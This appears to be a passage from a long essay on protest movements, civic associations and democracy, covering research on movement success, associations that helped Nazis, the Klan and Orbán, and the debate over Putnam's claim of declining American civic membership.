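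William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) had already presented evidence to the contrary. Gamson sampled 53 American groups that challenged authorities or employers between 1800 and 1945. He recorded whether opponents came to accept each group as a legitimate representative of its constituency and whether that constituency gained anything. Twenty groups achieved both and 22 achieved neither. Groups with a written constitution, a membership list and several levels of internal organization did better than looser ones, and groups that avoided splits did better than those that broke up.

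Gamson also found that groups prepared to use strikes, boycotts or violence did better than those that weren't, a result much closer to Piven and Cloward's view. He thought violence was more a sign of a group's confidence than a cause of its success. When the sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalyzed the 53 cases in 1980, he concluded that organization and tactics mattered little. Groups that wanted to replace their opponents nearly always failed, while most of the others eventually gained something, often during a war or an economic crisis. Gamson rejected this reading, and 53 cases are too few to rule out either man's interpretation.

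The two sides were closer than they seemed. Piven and Cloward objected to mass-membership organizations, but in the welfare rights movement they had favored small networks of organizers who would stir up protest. The CORE chapter in Tallahassee was roughly such a network.

### Counting campaigns around the world

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Fifty-three percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argued that nonviolent campaigns attracted more people from more parts of society, which made it easier to win over soldiers and officials.

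A campaign had to involve at least 1,000 people to be counted. Many movements that the police crushed in their first week are therefore missing, which makes the success rates look higher. Coders also had to decide whether a campaign in which some people threw stones was mainly nonviolent.

In 2020 Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, down from about 65 percent in the 1990s, though violent campaigns had done much worse. She thought recent campaigns were smaller and relied too much on street demonstrations. Thaler (2026), in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, adds that governments have better surveillance tools and face less foreign pressure. He also thinks that movements without formal leaders, many organized partly online, are harder to stop by arresting people but often can't agree on what should come next. An army or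 a disciplined party may then take power.

Protest campaigns seem more likely to succeed when trade unions take part, as Charles Butcher, John Gray and Liesel Mitchell found in *Striking It Free?* (2018). In *Organizations, Resistance, and Democracy* (2022), Jonathan Pinckney, Butcher and Jessica Braithwaite used records of which organizations had joined campaigns in Africa between 1990 and 2015 to study what happened afterward. They concluded that democracy gained more when the participants included groups with an everyday purpose, such as unions and religious bodies. These groups still have members to call on if a new government breaks its promises after the protest ends.

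Pinckney and Claire Trilling estimated the probability of stopping democratic backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power. According to Just Security's *Big Tents and Collective Action Can Defeat Authoritarianism*, they put it at about 7.5 percent when opponents relied only on elections, lawsuits and legislatures, and at 51.7 percent when a civil resistance movement also used protests, boycotts or strikes. The essay argues for building such movements and was written by someone whose job is to build them. "Stopping" is also hard to define. In 2023 Poland's Law and Justice party lost control of parliament but kept the presidency, and careful researchers could disagree about whether backsliding had been stopped.

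### Why the gap may mislead

Suppose there are 100 backsliding leaders, and half of them are unpopular. Unpopular leaders fall 60 percent of the time whether or not anyone protests, and popular leaders never fall, so protest has no effect. But people mostly protest against leaders who are already disliked, so movements arise against 40 of the 50 unpopular leaders and only 5 of the 50 popular ones. Of the 45 leaders who face a movement, 24 fall, or 53 percent. Of the 55 who don't, 6 fall, or 11 percent.

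That gap is almost as wide as the one Pinckney and Trilling reported, and none of it comes from protest. Real leaders don't fall into such clear groups, and protest can itself make a leader unpopular, so this doesn't show that movements are useless. The bias can also make movements look weaker than they are. If people take to the streets mainly after courts and elections have failed them, movements get the hardest cases. Comparisons of campaigns with and without unions have the same problem, since union leaders may prefer to join a campaign that is already winning.

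Researchers can get around this by using rain, which keeps some people at home for reasons unrelated to politics. Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and David Yanagizawa-Drott did so in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), a study of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. The movement held rallies across the United States on April 15, 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns. The economists compared counties where it rained that day with counties where rain had been equally likely but did not fall.

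Tea Party rallies were bigger in counties where it didn't rain that day. Afterwards those counties had more local Tea Party activists and more donations, and Republicans won more votes there in the 2010 congressional elections. The extra votes outnumbered the extra protesters, which suggests that the rallies changed the behavior of people who had not attended. A researcher who found in 2010 that Republicans had done well wherever the Tea Party had a strong local group might have given the group all the credit, when good weather at a rally had helped to produce both the strong group and the Republican votes. However, the study can't show that protest needs no organizers, because someone had called each rally before anybody knew whether it would rain.

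The sit-ins did less to build organizations. In the 334 southern cities, NAACP branch membership rose by 18 percent in 1960, and CORE expanded from 12 cities to 22 by the middle of 1962. But Biggs and Andrews found that these organizations grew no more in cities that had held sit-ins than in similar cities that hadn't. CORE and King's organization had been too busy keeping protests going to set up many chapters. The clearest organizational result was SNCC, which grew out of a conference of student protesters in April 1960.

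### Acting before the courts are captured

Existing organizations have a further advantage if time is short. Beissinger argues in *Civil Society Resistance to Democratic Backsliding* that a backsliding leader is easiest to stop while courts, legislatures and elections still work, because protesters can then pressure people with the power to remove him. Once the leader controls those institutions, opponents face something close to a dictatorship.

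Beissinger examined 24 backsliding democracies. By the end of 2022, half of their leaders had lost power. In five of the countries (South Korea, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Zambia and the United States), the leader was unpopular and still constrained by institutions, and all five lost power. In South Korea, mass protests over a corruption scandal helped split President Park Geun-hye's party, and almost half of its representatives voted to impeach her. In the Czech Republic, the movement Million Moments for Democracy worked to get people to the polls, and Prime Minister Andrej Babiš narrowly lost the 2021 election.

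Five cases are a small sample, and Beissinger measured fallen leaders' popularity in the year before they fell, when protest may already have reduced it. Leaders who are removed can also return to office, as Babiš, Slovakia's Robert Fico and Donald Trump have since done. Beissinger warned that removing a leader is only a first step, and that people have to stay active after the sense of emergency has passed.

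Nearly all the leaders who survived had faced large protests too. In Nicaragua the government put down thousands of them from 2018 onwards. Popularity can also protect a leader. Indian protesters had little effect on Prime Minister Narendra Modi, whose approval stood at around 70 percent in 2023. This leaves protesters much less time in which they can succeed. A newly elected leader usually faces working courts but still has most of his voters behind him, and by the time he loses their support he may control the courts. Groups can also fail to cooperate, as Ecuador's unions and indigenous organizations did against President Rafael Correa, and some side with the leader.

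### The American protests of 2025 and 2026

Trump's opponents began protesting again soon after he returned to office in January 2025. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a research group that logs American protests, recorded more than 2,000 in February 2025, about twice as many as in February 2017. Millions of people attended the "No Kings" demonstrations in June and October 2025.

Both older and newer groups organized these events. Indivisible, one of the main organizers of No Kings, has a network of local groups, many formed after Trump's first election. Large unions and the American Civil Liberties Union, a legal advocacy group, also backed the demonstrations. But 50501, another group involved, began in early 2025 as a suggestion on Reddit. As in 1960, an idea could spread between cities through the media, and people in each city had to decide where to meet.

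Older organizations did much of the work away from the marches. According to Just Security, more than two dozen religious groups sued over a policy that made it easier for immigration officers to make arrests at houses of worship, and a union representing workers in 37 federal agencies sued over its bargaining rights. In January 2026, unions and clergy in Minnesota were among those who called on people to stay away from work, school and shops for a day to protest a federal immigration operation during which an officer had shot and killed a Minneapolis woman, Renee Good. A pastor can ask a whole congregation at once to stay home, and a union can at least tell its members what their contract allows.

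Crowd counts can't show how much these groups added, because a town with an active Indivisible group probably also has more people who would have protested anyway. Measuring the groups' effect would take a comparison like the one Andrews and Biggs made for 1960, between places that already had such groups and similar places that didn't.

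## When dense associations serve anti-democratic movements

The membership lists, meeting rooms and trust that associations provide are as useful to a movement that wants to end democracy as to one that wants to save it. Many political scientists have nevertheless treated a country's associations, together called civil society, as a sign of how healthy its democracy is. Putnam gave the best-known version of this view in *Making Democracy Work* (1993), a study of regional government in Italy. He argued that even a choir or a bird-watching club teaches its members to cooperate, and that "Democratic government is strengthened, not weakened, when it faces a vigorous civil society."

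### Clubs and weak parties in Weimar Germany

The Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, began after the First World War and ended when Hitler took power in 1933. Writers such as Hannah Arendt and the sociologist William Kornhauser later put much of the blame for its collapse on isolation. They thought that modern industry had cut people off from their old communities, that too few associations had replaced these, and that lonely people joined the Nazis to belong somewhere.

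Berman (1997), in *Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic*, argued that Germany had many associations but lacked strong parties. The number of local associations grew throughout the 1920s. Before the First World War, most parties, apart from the Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre Party, had been loose circles of local notables who were active only around elections. The liberal parties tried to build up local branches after the war but then neglected them. Many middle-class people, hit hard by the inflation of 1922–23, decided that these parties served big business. By 1928, small splinter parties were winning more votes than the traditional parties of the middle.

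Middle-class Protestants put their energy into clubs instead. One of Berman's examples is the Stahlhelm ("steel helmet"), a veterans' organization with between 500,000 and 600,000 members at its peak. It attracted people from different classes and regions, ran itself fairly democratically and encouraged participation, so by Putnam's standards it should have been good for democracy. But it also wanted Germany to rearm and acquire more territory, and many members gave it the loyalty they had once given to center-right parties.

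The Nazis won 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928 and were the largest party four years later. The Depression and Hitler's political skill contributed a lot to this rise. Berman adds that the party deliberately recruited people who were already active in clubs, because they could organize and their neighbors knew them. The historian Rudy Koshar identified at least 200 people in the university town of Marburg who had joined the party before Hitler took office. Together they had 375 ties to other local groups. One was Emil Wissner, a salesman who had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the party in 1929 and won over many people in his clubs. The Nazis also sent activists into associations to push opponents out of leading positions.

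The evidence from Marburg can't settle the question alone, because people who like joining things will join parties as well as gymnastics clubs. Nazis who belonged to many clubs might have been found in any town. A better test is whether the party grew faster in towns that had more clubs.

### Counting clubs in 229 towns

In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) compared the number of associations in German towns and cities with how many residents joined the Nazi Party. They used city directories from the 1920s to count 22,127 associations in 229 towns and cities, leaving out political and religious groups. More than 45 percent were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs or animal-breeding societies. In a sample of Nazi Party membership cards, they found 9,169 people from these places who had joined between 1925 and January 1933.

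In the half of the towns with more clubs per person, about 35 of every 1,000 inhabitants joined the Nazi Party, compared with about 28 in the other half. Workers and Catholics were less likely to join and also formed fewer of the kinds of clubs listed in the directories, so Satyanath and colleagues controlled for both groups and for town size. With these controls, towns with twice as many clubs had about 16 percent more new members. In an average city of around 70,000 people, that meant roughly 300 members on top of 2,000.

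The Nazis also won more votes where there were more clubs. In 1928, when their average share in these towns was 3.4 percent, they won about 0.9 percentage points more in a town one standard deviation above the average in club density. In 1933 the same difference in density went with 1.4 points more, but by then their average share was 40 percent, so clubs can explain only a little of that year's result. Clubs seem to have mattered most in the 1920s, when few people had ever met a Nazi. One man recalled that he had thought of the party as a group of criminals until he found out that a colleague he respected was one of its local leaders. Towns where many people joined the party early also tended to gain more members later.

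Some other feature of these towns might explain both their clubs and their support for the Nazis, so Satyanath and colleagues traced the clubs' origins. Before 1848 the German states restricted associations heavily. The revolution of that year ended most of the restrictions, but how far and how fast depended on local officials. Clubs founded in this period tended to last. Towns whose associations had sent delegates to the Democratic Congresses of 1848, which called for universal human rights, had more clubs per person in the 1920s. The people who sent these delegates are unlikely to have passed on Nazi sympathies.

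The economists then used a method similar to the one other researchers had applied to rain and the Tea Party. They predicted each town's club density in the 1920s from the number of gymnasts it had in 1863 and the number of singers it had sent to a festival in Nuremberg in 1861. More people joined the Nazi Party in towns with a higher predicted density.

This method works only if the old gymnasts and singers had no other connection with Nazi recruitment 60 years later, which nobody can prove. Their towns may have had an unusually confident middle class, for example, which could have helped the Nazis in other ways. Its estimates were also two to four times larger than those from the simple comparison. Satyanath and colleagues think this is because the directories list clubs without their membership numbers, but it could also mean that the old membership figures reflect something besides clubs.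 When the economists compared only towns in the same state, the link in the simple comparison shrank by about half.

The historians Oded Heilbronner and Matthias Schmidt argued that middle-class clubs in the Black Forest were decaying after 1930, and that this gave the Nazis their opportunity. The directories can't rule that out, because they give only one count for each town, usually from around 1925. Both accounts could be true if the Nazis first recruited through healthy clubs and later gained from the collapse of weak ones.

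### Towns under stable state governments

Weimar Germany was a federation, and some of its states were much better governed than others. National governments fell often, but in Prussia, the largest state, a coalition of Social Democrats, the Catholic Centre and left-liberals governed from 1919 to 1932. The Prussian parliament could not bring down a government without agreeing on a new one.

Satyanath and colleagues ranked the German states by political stability, measured by how long the same government had held office, how long the same party had held office, and how long at least one party from the pro-democratic coalition had governed. Outside Prussia, they found a strong link between clubs and Nazi membership in 58 towns in the less stable states, but none in 48 towns in the more stable states. In Prussia the link was weak and could have been due to chance.

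"Bowling for Fascism" suggests that dense associations helped the Nazis less in stable states such as Prussia because people there had more reason to trust democracy. But the Prussian government also cracked down on Nazi and Communist paramilitaries, banned many of their rallies and stopped Hitler from speaking in the state for long periods. A Nazi in a Prussian gymnastics club may have had fewer events to invite people to. The comparison can't separate these explanations, which matters to anyone hoping to copy Prussia. Stability also didn't keep all voters away from the Nazis. Anhalt, the most stable state in the paper's ranking, got a Nazi head of government in May 1932.

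### Italy, Spain and Romania

The combination of strong clubs and weak parties may have been dangerous in other countries too. In *The Civic Foundations of Fascism in Europe* (2010), Riley compared Italy, Spain and Romania, which all became dictatorships between the wars. According to a summary in Historical Materialism's *New from Verso*, he argues that voluntary associations were growing quickly in these countries while the upper classes had only weak parties. No part of the elite could win broad consent to its leadership, and fascism grew out of this crisis.

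The kind of association influenced the kind of regime. Italian associations were largely independent, and Italy developed a fascist party with a mass membership. In Spain, the Catholic Church and other elites controlled much of associational life, which led to what Riley calls traditionalist fascism. In Romania, the state dominated associations, and Riley calls the result statist fascism.

In *Pathways to Fascism*, a review of Riley's book, Paxton reads Riley as saying that any kind of association, not only independent ones, can help fascists when no elite is firmly in charge. Alfredo Rocco, a theorist of Italian Fascism, wrote of "colonizing" associations, and Riley describes them as conveyor belts. The Italian case is awkward for Putnam because Emilia-Romagna, one of the regions he most admired for its civic life, was also a stronghold of the early Fascist squads.

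Riley's evidence from 20 Italian regions conflicts with that of the political scientist Spencer Wellhofer, who studied Italian election results and found that associations had held fascism back, though only in some elections. All three countries Riley compares became dictatorships, so the comparison is better at explaining why the regimes differed than why democracy failed. Explaining that failure would require a close look at countries with many associations where democracy survived.

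### The Ku Klux Klan as an association

Like many American membership federations of the time, the Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s had local chapters under state and national bodies, although its national leaders appointed the state leaders. At its peak it had more than a million white Protestant members. In some cities these members, like Marburg's Nazis, were not on the margins of society. Fryer and Levitt (2012), in *Hatred and Profits*, combined Klan records with census data and found that they were better educated than the typical American and more likely to hold professional jobs.

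Klan recruiters worked on commission. A new member paid $10 to join, and the recruiter usually kept $4 of it. D. C. Stephenson, the Indiana leader, made about $200,000 a year, according to Quartz's *The KKK was once a giant pyramid scheme*, when the average American income was below $700. In 1925 a jury convicted him of murdering a young woman, and the Indiana Klan soon collapsed.

Fryer and Levitt found little evidence that the Klan affected votes or where Black and foreign-born people lived. In an earlier version of the article (2007), they also reported that politicians the Klan favored had little discernible effect on legislation once elected. A large membership, then, does not necessarily get what it wants. But averages can hide successes. In 1922 the Klan campaigned for an Oregon law that would have closed most Catholic schools by requiring children to attend public ones. Voters approved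 it, and it failed only because the Supreme Court struck it down in 1925. Vote totals also don't measure how frightened the Klan's targets were.

The Klan of the 1960s was much smaller and failed in its main aim of stopping the civil rights movement. Its effect on voting seems to have lasted longer. In *Political Polarization as a Social Movement Outcome*, McVeigh, Cunningham and Farrell (2014) compared presidential voting between 1960 and 2000 across counties in ten southern states. Republican support grew more in counties where the Klan had been active in the 1960s, even after they allowed for other influences.

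Few of these new Republicans had been in the Klan. Thousands of nonmembers came to watch its rallies, and Cunningham told The Chicago Reporter, in *The political legacy of the KKK*, that in counties where the Klan was recruiting, it was "impossible to not talk about your political beliefs." McVeigh and colleagues think arguments about the Klan broke up friendships, so that people talked politics mostly with others on their own side and stayed loyal to their new party after the Klan had faded. In a survey taken decades later, white southerners' racial attitudes predicted how they voted only in counties where the Klan had been active.

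It is hard to be sure that the Klan caused white people to leave the Democrats. Its organizers probably went where white people were already angriest about civil rights, and those people might have left anyway. The statistical controls account for that anger only to the extent that someone had measured it beforehand.

### Hungary's Civic Circles

Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's 2002 election after one term as prime minister and then asked his supporters to form small local groups called Civic Circles. *Rebuilding the Hungarian right through conquering civil society* (Greskovits, 2020) traces how the circles connected scattered right-wing organizations, gave the right new holidays and heroes, and brought people out to demonstrate. The members were mostly educated, middle-class and urban. Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the elections of 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022 and used its large majorities to rewrite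 the constitution and weaken the courts.

Greskovits thinks the work of these middle-class activists may have mattered as much as the votes of Fidesz's less educated supporters. He doesn't claim that the circles explain everything. Fidesz won in 2010 partly because the governing Socialists had discredited themselves and the financial crisis had hit Hungary badly. The circles may do more to explain how the party kept its support afterwards. Between 2010 and 2014, the biggest demonstrations in Hungary were pro-government marches. Beissinger argues that a leader is easiest to stop while courts still work and voters have turned against him, but a loyal network can delay voters from turning.

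### What sets the direction

Putnam's distinction between bonding and bridging ties is one way to defend his original claim. He thought that groups of similar people could do harm, while groups that brought different people together should do good. Satyanath and colleagues tested this by separating clubs open to almost anyone, such as chess clubs, from exclusive ones, such as gentlemen's clubs. The Nazis recruited more people where there were more clubs of either kind. The link was somewhat stronger for exclusive clubs, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on. When a shopkeeper, a teacher and a clerk belong to the same chess club, a Nazi among them can reach three different circles of friends.

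Berman's explanation, that dense associations serve anti-democratic movements when parties and institutions are weak, fits more of the evidence, including the differences among German states and the cases of Riley's three countries. But it doesn't fit Hungary, where a strong party built much of the associational network itself and then attacked the institutions, so a strong party protects democracy only if its leaders are willing to lose elections.

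Leaders' purposes therefore matter a great deal, though members don't follow their leaders everywhere. Orbán wanted to return to office, and his supporters wanted him to. Stephenson mostly wanted money, and his members left when he disgraced them. In many of the German clubs, the leaders had no political purpose, which left room for someone like Wissner, who had one.

The clubs of German workers and Catholics had closer ties to politics, since many were part of the networks around the Social Democrats or the Centre Party. The Nazis found these two groups the hardest to recruit before 1933. Berman notes that these separate networks divided German society further. They may still have protected their members from Nazi recruitment, because members already had a party and heard about politics from people committed to it.

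Some of these organizations had saved the republic before. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The unions and Social Democratic leaders called a general strike, about 12 million people stopped work, and the coup collapsed within days. When the national government removed Prussia's elected government in July 1932, the unions and the Social Democrats still had millions of members. But more than 5 million Germans were unemployed, so strikers would have been easy to replace, and union and party leaders decided not to call a strike.

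Organizations help people act together. How people use that ability depends on their leaders, their political ties and what they think they can win. A general fall in membership would therefore hinder a future Nazi Party as well as a future general strike, though probably not equally. A government that already controls the police and the budget can manage without many volunteers, while its opponents have few other resources.

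## Whether Americans have stopped joining

In 1995 Putnam published an article called "Bowling Alone," which he later expanded into the book. The title refers to his finding that between 1980 and 1993 the number of Americans who bowled rose by 10 percent, while the number who bowled in leagues fell by 40 percent. League members meet every week, and somebody has to collect the dues. Someone who bowls only with a relative may enjoy it just as much, but has fewer people to call if his plant closes.

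Putnam concluded that Americans had been withdrawing from organized life since the 1960s. Other researchers, often using the same surveys, found much smaller losses or none. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things.

### What Putnam counted

In *Bowling Alone*, Robert Putnam collected the membership rolls of 32 national associations with local chapters, including the Parent-Teacher Association (PTA), Rotary clubs and the Veterans of Foreign Wars. He divided each one's membership by the number of people who could have joined, which for the PTA meant families with children. On average, these rates more than doubled between the early 1940s and their peak around 1960, then fell by nearly half by 1997. Most of the associations were already prominent in the middle of the century, so the average would miss any newer groups that replaced them.

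Membership rolls don't show what members do, so Putnam also used surveys. In Roper polls, the share of Americans who had served as a club officer in the past year was 42 percent lower in 1993–94 than in 1973–74, so fewer people were getting practice at running a group. The share who had attended a public meeting on town or school affairs was 35 percent lower. In a yearly consumer survey by the advertising agency DDB Needham, average attendance at club meetings fell from 12 a year in the mid-1970s to 5 in 1999. People also had friends over less often, about 8 times a year, down from 14 or 15.

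### Generations, television, work and sprawl

Putnam roughly estimated that pressures of time and money, including those on couples who both work, caused no more than 10 percent of the decline, and that suburban sprawl and commuting caused another 10 percent. He attributed perhaps 25 percent to television and other electronic entertainment, and perhaps half to the gradual replacement of the generation that had lived through the Depression and the Second World War by people who joined less. The last two shares can't simply be added, because the later generations grew up with television, so part of the decline remains unexplained.

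Generational replacement can shrink associations without anyone quitting, and a club secretary would notice only that the members were getting older. Suppose 60 percent of people born before 1930 belong to a club all their lives, compared with 40 percent of people born later. As the older group falls from 70 percent of adults to 20 percent, the share of all adults who belong to a club falls from 54 percent to 44 percent.

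### Rival counts

The political scientist Everett Carll Ladd argued in *The Ladd Report* (1999) that Putnam had counted the groups that shrank but missed the ones that replaced them. Many parents had left the PTA for independent groups at their own schools, which did the same work without sending dues to a national body. Youth soccer and environmental groups had grown, and Ladd thought volunteering and charitable giving were healthy.

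An independent parents' group can run a school fair as well as the PTA can, but it has no state or national body, so its members can't easily join parents in other districts to oppose cuts to school budgets. The other replacements are also imperfect. Youth soccer leagues mostly enroll children, though the parents meet on the sidelines. Many members of environmental groups only send a check, a change that the scholar Theda Skocpol has traced across American associations.

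In 1999 the sociologist Pamela Paxton separated trust from membership using the General Social Survey, a survey of national samples of American adults conducted since 1972. Americans' trust in one another fell between 1975 and 1994. Their trust in institutions dropped after scandals, but neither it nor their associations declined overall. They spent fewer evenings with neighbors but more with friends outside the neighborhood.

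The economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn compared ten surveys and time-use studies and concluded that writers had overstated the decline since 1952. Among adults aged 25 to 54, membership in groups other than churches fell only slightly between 1952 and 1972. Later trends in the same age group varied a lot from one measure to another:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to any group | 77% (1974) | 72% (1994) |
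| Belongs to a church-affiliated group | 40% (1974) | 31% (1994) |
| Belongs to a professional group | 15% (1974) | 23% (1994) |
| Volunteered in the past year | 29% (1974) | 26% (1989) |
| Spent any time on an organization that day | 8% (1965) | 5% (1985) |
| Visited friends or went to a party that day | 41% (1965) | 27% (1985) |
| Often spends an evening with neighbors | 43% (1974) | 30% (1998) |
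| Entertains at home at least 12 times a year (married people only) | 41% (1975) | 20% (1998) |

Membership fell much less than entertaining at home did. The share of people who often spent an evening with friends or relatives didn't fall at all, so some people may have kept meeting but stopped cooking for each other. Costa and Kahn also warned that a 1967 survey may have overstated membership compared with the others. Putnam's 1995 article measured the fall in memberships from that year, so it may have overstated the fall.

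Education complicates all these comparisons. Americans with more schooling join more groups, and many more Americans had been to college in 1994 than in 1974, so one might have expected membership to rise. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, Costa and Kahn found that people in metropolitan areas were about 10 percentage points less likely to belong to a group in the early 1990s than in the late 1970s, about twice the unadjusted fall of 5 points.

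The figure adjusted for education is right only if schooling itself makes people join. Graduates may have joined in the past because they were scarce and committees sought them out. In that case, more degrees would not have produced more joiners, and the adjustment exaggerates the decline. Either way, the raw figure is the better measure of how many people in a town could turn up to a meeting.

Costa and Kahn also disagreed with Putnam about the causes. The share of married women aged 25 to 54 in the labor force rose from 43 percent in 1970 to 71 percent in 1990, and they thought this increase was the main reason people socialized less at home. They thought income inequality mattered more for volunteering and membership, because people in more unequal metropolitan areas joined less. They doubted that television explained the decline among women, whose viewing had hardly changed since 1975.

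Their explanation is also incomplete. Inequality and the growing mix of immigrants and native-born people together accounted for 38 percent of the fall in membership, leaving the rest unexplained. When they used a stricter method to test whether inequality was a cause, the estimates were too imprecise to tell.

### Falling trust

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that Americans came to trust each other less. In the General Social Survey, 46 percent of adults said in 1972 that most people can be trusted, and 34 percent did in 2018. The political scientist April Clark found in the survey's data from 1972 to 2012 that trust fell gradually but considerably, while how much people socialized or took part in groups changed little. The September 11 attacks, which some scholars thought had brought Americans together, made no visible difference to the trend.

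Clark found little sign of the generational effect that Putnam thought important. Once she allowed for differences in education, race and religion, later generations were not clearly less trusting than earlier ones. She also found that higher inequality was associated with less joining and trust, but with more time with family and friends. That pattern would weaken bridging ties but leave bonding ties intact.

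Researchers can use the same survey and disagree about generational differences because a person's age is always the current year minus her birth year. If each year's newborns grew up to be one point less trusting than the previous year's and never changed after that, the data would look the same as if everyone lost one point of trust each calendar year and gained one on each birthday. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with any survey, however large, without assuming something about how people change as they age.

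If the decline is generational, it will continue as older people die, whatever anyone does. But if it comes from conditions that affect everyone, such as inequality, it could reverse when those conditions change.

It is less clear how much the loss of trust weakens collective action, because the survey measures trust in people in general, while a strike depends on whether workers trust the people on their shift.

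### One town, three counts

Membership rolls, surveys and time diaries can show different trends and all be accurate. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 700 belong to at least one group. At first each member attends 12 meetings a year, and twenty years later each attends 5. A survey asking whether people belong to any group finds 70 percent both times. Time diaries, in which people write down what they did that day, show a large drop, because the number of people at a meeting on an average day has fallen from 23 to about 10. If half of the PTA's members also switch to an independent parents' group, the PTA's roll halves, but the move doesn't change the survey or diary results.

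The General Social Survey could also miss losses because it recorded only whether people belonged to each of 16 types of group, such as sports groups or labor unions. Someone who gave up three of her four sports clubs would have given the same answer as before.

American figures from the mid-1970s to the 1990s roughly resemble the imaginary town's. The share of 25-to-54-year-olds who belonged to at least one group fell by 5 percentage points, while average attendance at club meetings fell by more than half. People who never attend are still counted as members, but they are unlikely to have made friends through the group.

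### Who answers surveys

In a 1990 Gallup survey, 54 percent of American adults said they had volunteered in the past year. A 1989 Census Bureau survey put the figure at 20 percent. About 95 percent of the people the Census Bureau approached took part, compared with roughly 20 percent of those Gallup approached. People who agree to answer surveys may well be more likely to volunteer, which would make Gallup's figure too high. The Census figure was probably too low, because one member of a household could answer for the others and might not know about all their volunteering.

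The gap is still there. In a December 2025 Gallup poll, 63 percent of Americans said they had volunteered in the past year, more than twice the latest Census rate, discussed below.

A constant bias of this kind would not distort a trend, but response rates change. If people who don't join things become less willing to answer surveys, membership can look steady while it is falling. The General Social Survey may have had the opposite problem. Its response rate rose for a time, which probably brought in more people who don't join things and made the decline look steeper than it was.

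In a 2025 survey, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, made a particular effort to reach people who usually ignore surveys. According to its *2025 Cross-Sectional Engagement Survey methodology* (2026), the survey firm wrote to 20,751 addresses and put dollar bills in the envelopes. It later sent a paper questionnaire and a $5 bill to households that hadn't replied. Of the 5,393 people who took part, 2,500 answered on paper. The response rate was still only 28 percent.

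### The record since 2004

The General Social Survey last included its questions about membership in 2004, so Clark's evidence on groups ends well before her evidence on trust. Inbar Weiss, Paxton and their co-authors built a new measure of social capital in response. But a new series can't show whether the old one would have kept falling, and no single measure of membership runs from the 1970s to the present.

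The best current source is a survey that the Census Bureau and AmeriCorps, the federal agency for volunteering, have run every two years since 2017. U.S. Census Bureau (2024) reported that 28.3 percent of people aged 16 and over had volunteered through an organization in the year to September 2023. The rate was 30 percent in 2019 and 23.2 percent in 2021, during the pandemic.

But volunteers were giving less time. Average hours per volunteer fell from 96.5 a year in 2017 to 70 in 2023, and the median fell from 40 to 24. Averaged over everyone aged 16 and over, including people who didn't volunteer, hours fell by about a third, from about 29 to about 20. The share of people volunteering was about 30 percent in 2017 and almost the same in 2023, so the rate alone does not show this decline.

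One in four Americans belonged to an organization in 2023, two points below the level before the pandemic, according to AmeriCorps' *Renewed Engagement in American Civic Life* (2024). The gap between this figure and the 72 percent in the 1994 General Social Survey does not show that membership collapsed. The 1994 figure covers a narrower age range, and interviewers read out a long list of groups, including unions and church groups, which jogs people's memories.

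Even small changes to a questionnaire can affect survey results. The measured volunteering rate rose from 25 percent in 2015 to 30 percent in 2017, when the Census Bureau and AmeriCorps moved the question from the beginning of the survey to the end. AmeriCorps thinks the true rate probably hardly changed.

Some informal activity has held up better than membership. In the year to September 2023, 54 percent of Americans exchanged favors with neighbors, and 22 percent worked with neighbors on something for the community, the highest share since 2017. The share who boycotted products, or bought them for political reasons, rose from 14 to 17 percent between 2017 and 2023, but people can do this alone. Meanwhile, the share who discussed political or local issues with friends or family at least a few times a week fell from 39 to 31 percent. People who help each other but don't discuss these issues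 may not learn that they share a grievance.

The Census Bureau and AmeriCorps repeated the survey in September 2025, according to AmeriCorps' *2025 CEV Update*, and released the data on December 1, 2026. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau and AmeriCorps Release 2025 Civic Engagement and Volunteering Survey* (2026) lists the survey's subjects but gives no rates. In Gallup's poll, 63 percent said they had volunteered, seven points more than in 2021, which suggests that volunteering was still above its pandemic level in late 2025.

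### Who still belongs

The best-supported claims of decline are that, between the 1970s and the 1990s, Americans went to fewer club meetings, served less often as officers and had fewer guests at home. The evidence that they trusted each other less is also strong. The evidence that fewer people belonged to any group at all is weaker, because the raw fall was small and its size depends on how researchers account for education. Evidence since 2004 shows that volunteering dropped sharply during the pandemic and has not fully recovered, and that volunteer hours have fallen steadily, but it doesn't show whether Americans belong to fewer groups than their parents did.

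Averages also hide large differences between people. *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life* (Shearer, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Pew's 2025 survey to sort American adults into groups.

"Mobilizers," 9 percent of adults, are highly active in politics, community life, religion and following the news. "Connectors," 28 percent, join groups and give to charity but do much less in politics. "Spectators," 31 percent, follow the news but seldom take part in anything else, and "Outsiders," also 31 percent, do little of either.

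In the past year, 73 percent of Mobilizers and 65 percent of Connectors belonged to a group. These members make up about 25 of every 100 adults, and only about 30 of every 100 adults belonged to any group. Most members therefore come from these two categories, which together include a little over a third of adults.

Younger adults are much more likely to watch than to join. Among those under 30, 46 percent are Spectators and 15 percent are Connectors. Among those 65 and over, 19 percent are Spectators and 43 percent are Connectors. This could mean that a generation of joiners is dying out, as Putnam thought, or that people join when they have children and a mortgage. It isn't possible to tell which from a single survey, though the Census Bureau found that millennials, then aged 27 to 42, made some of the largest relative gains in volunteering between 2021 and 2023.

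Education and income divide people just as clearly. Mobilizers and Connectors tend to have more of both than other Americans, while about half of Outsiders have no more than a high school diploma. The Survey Center on American Life's 2024 American Social Capital Survey also found that college graduates participated more in community groups. In that survey, 24 percent of people with a high school education or less had no close friends, compared with 10 percent of college graduates.

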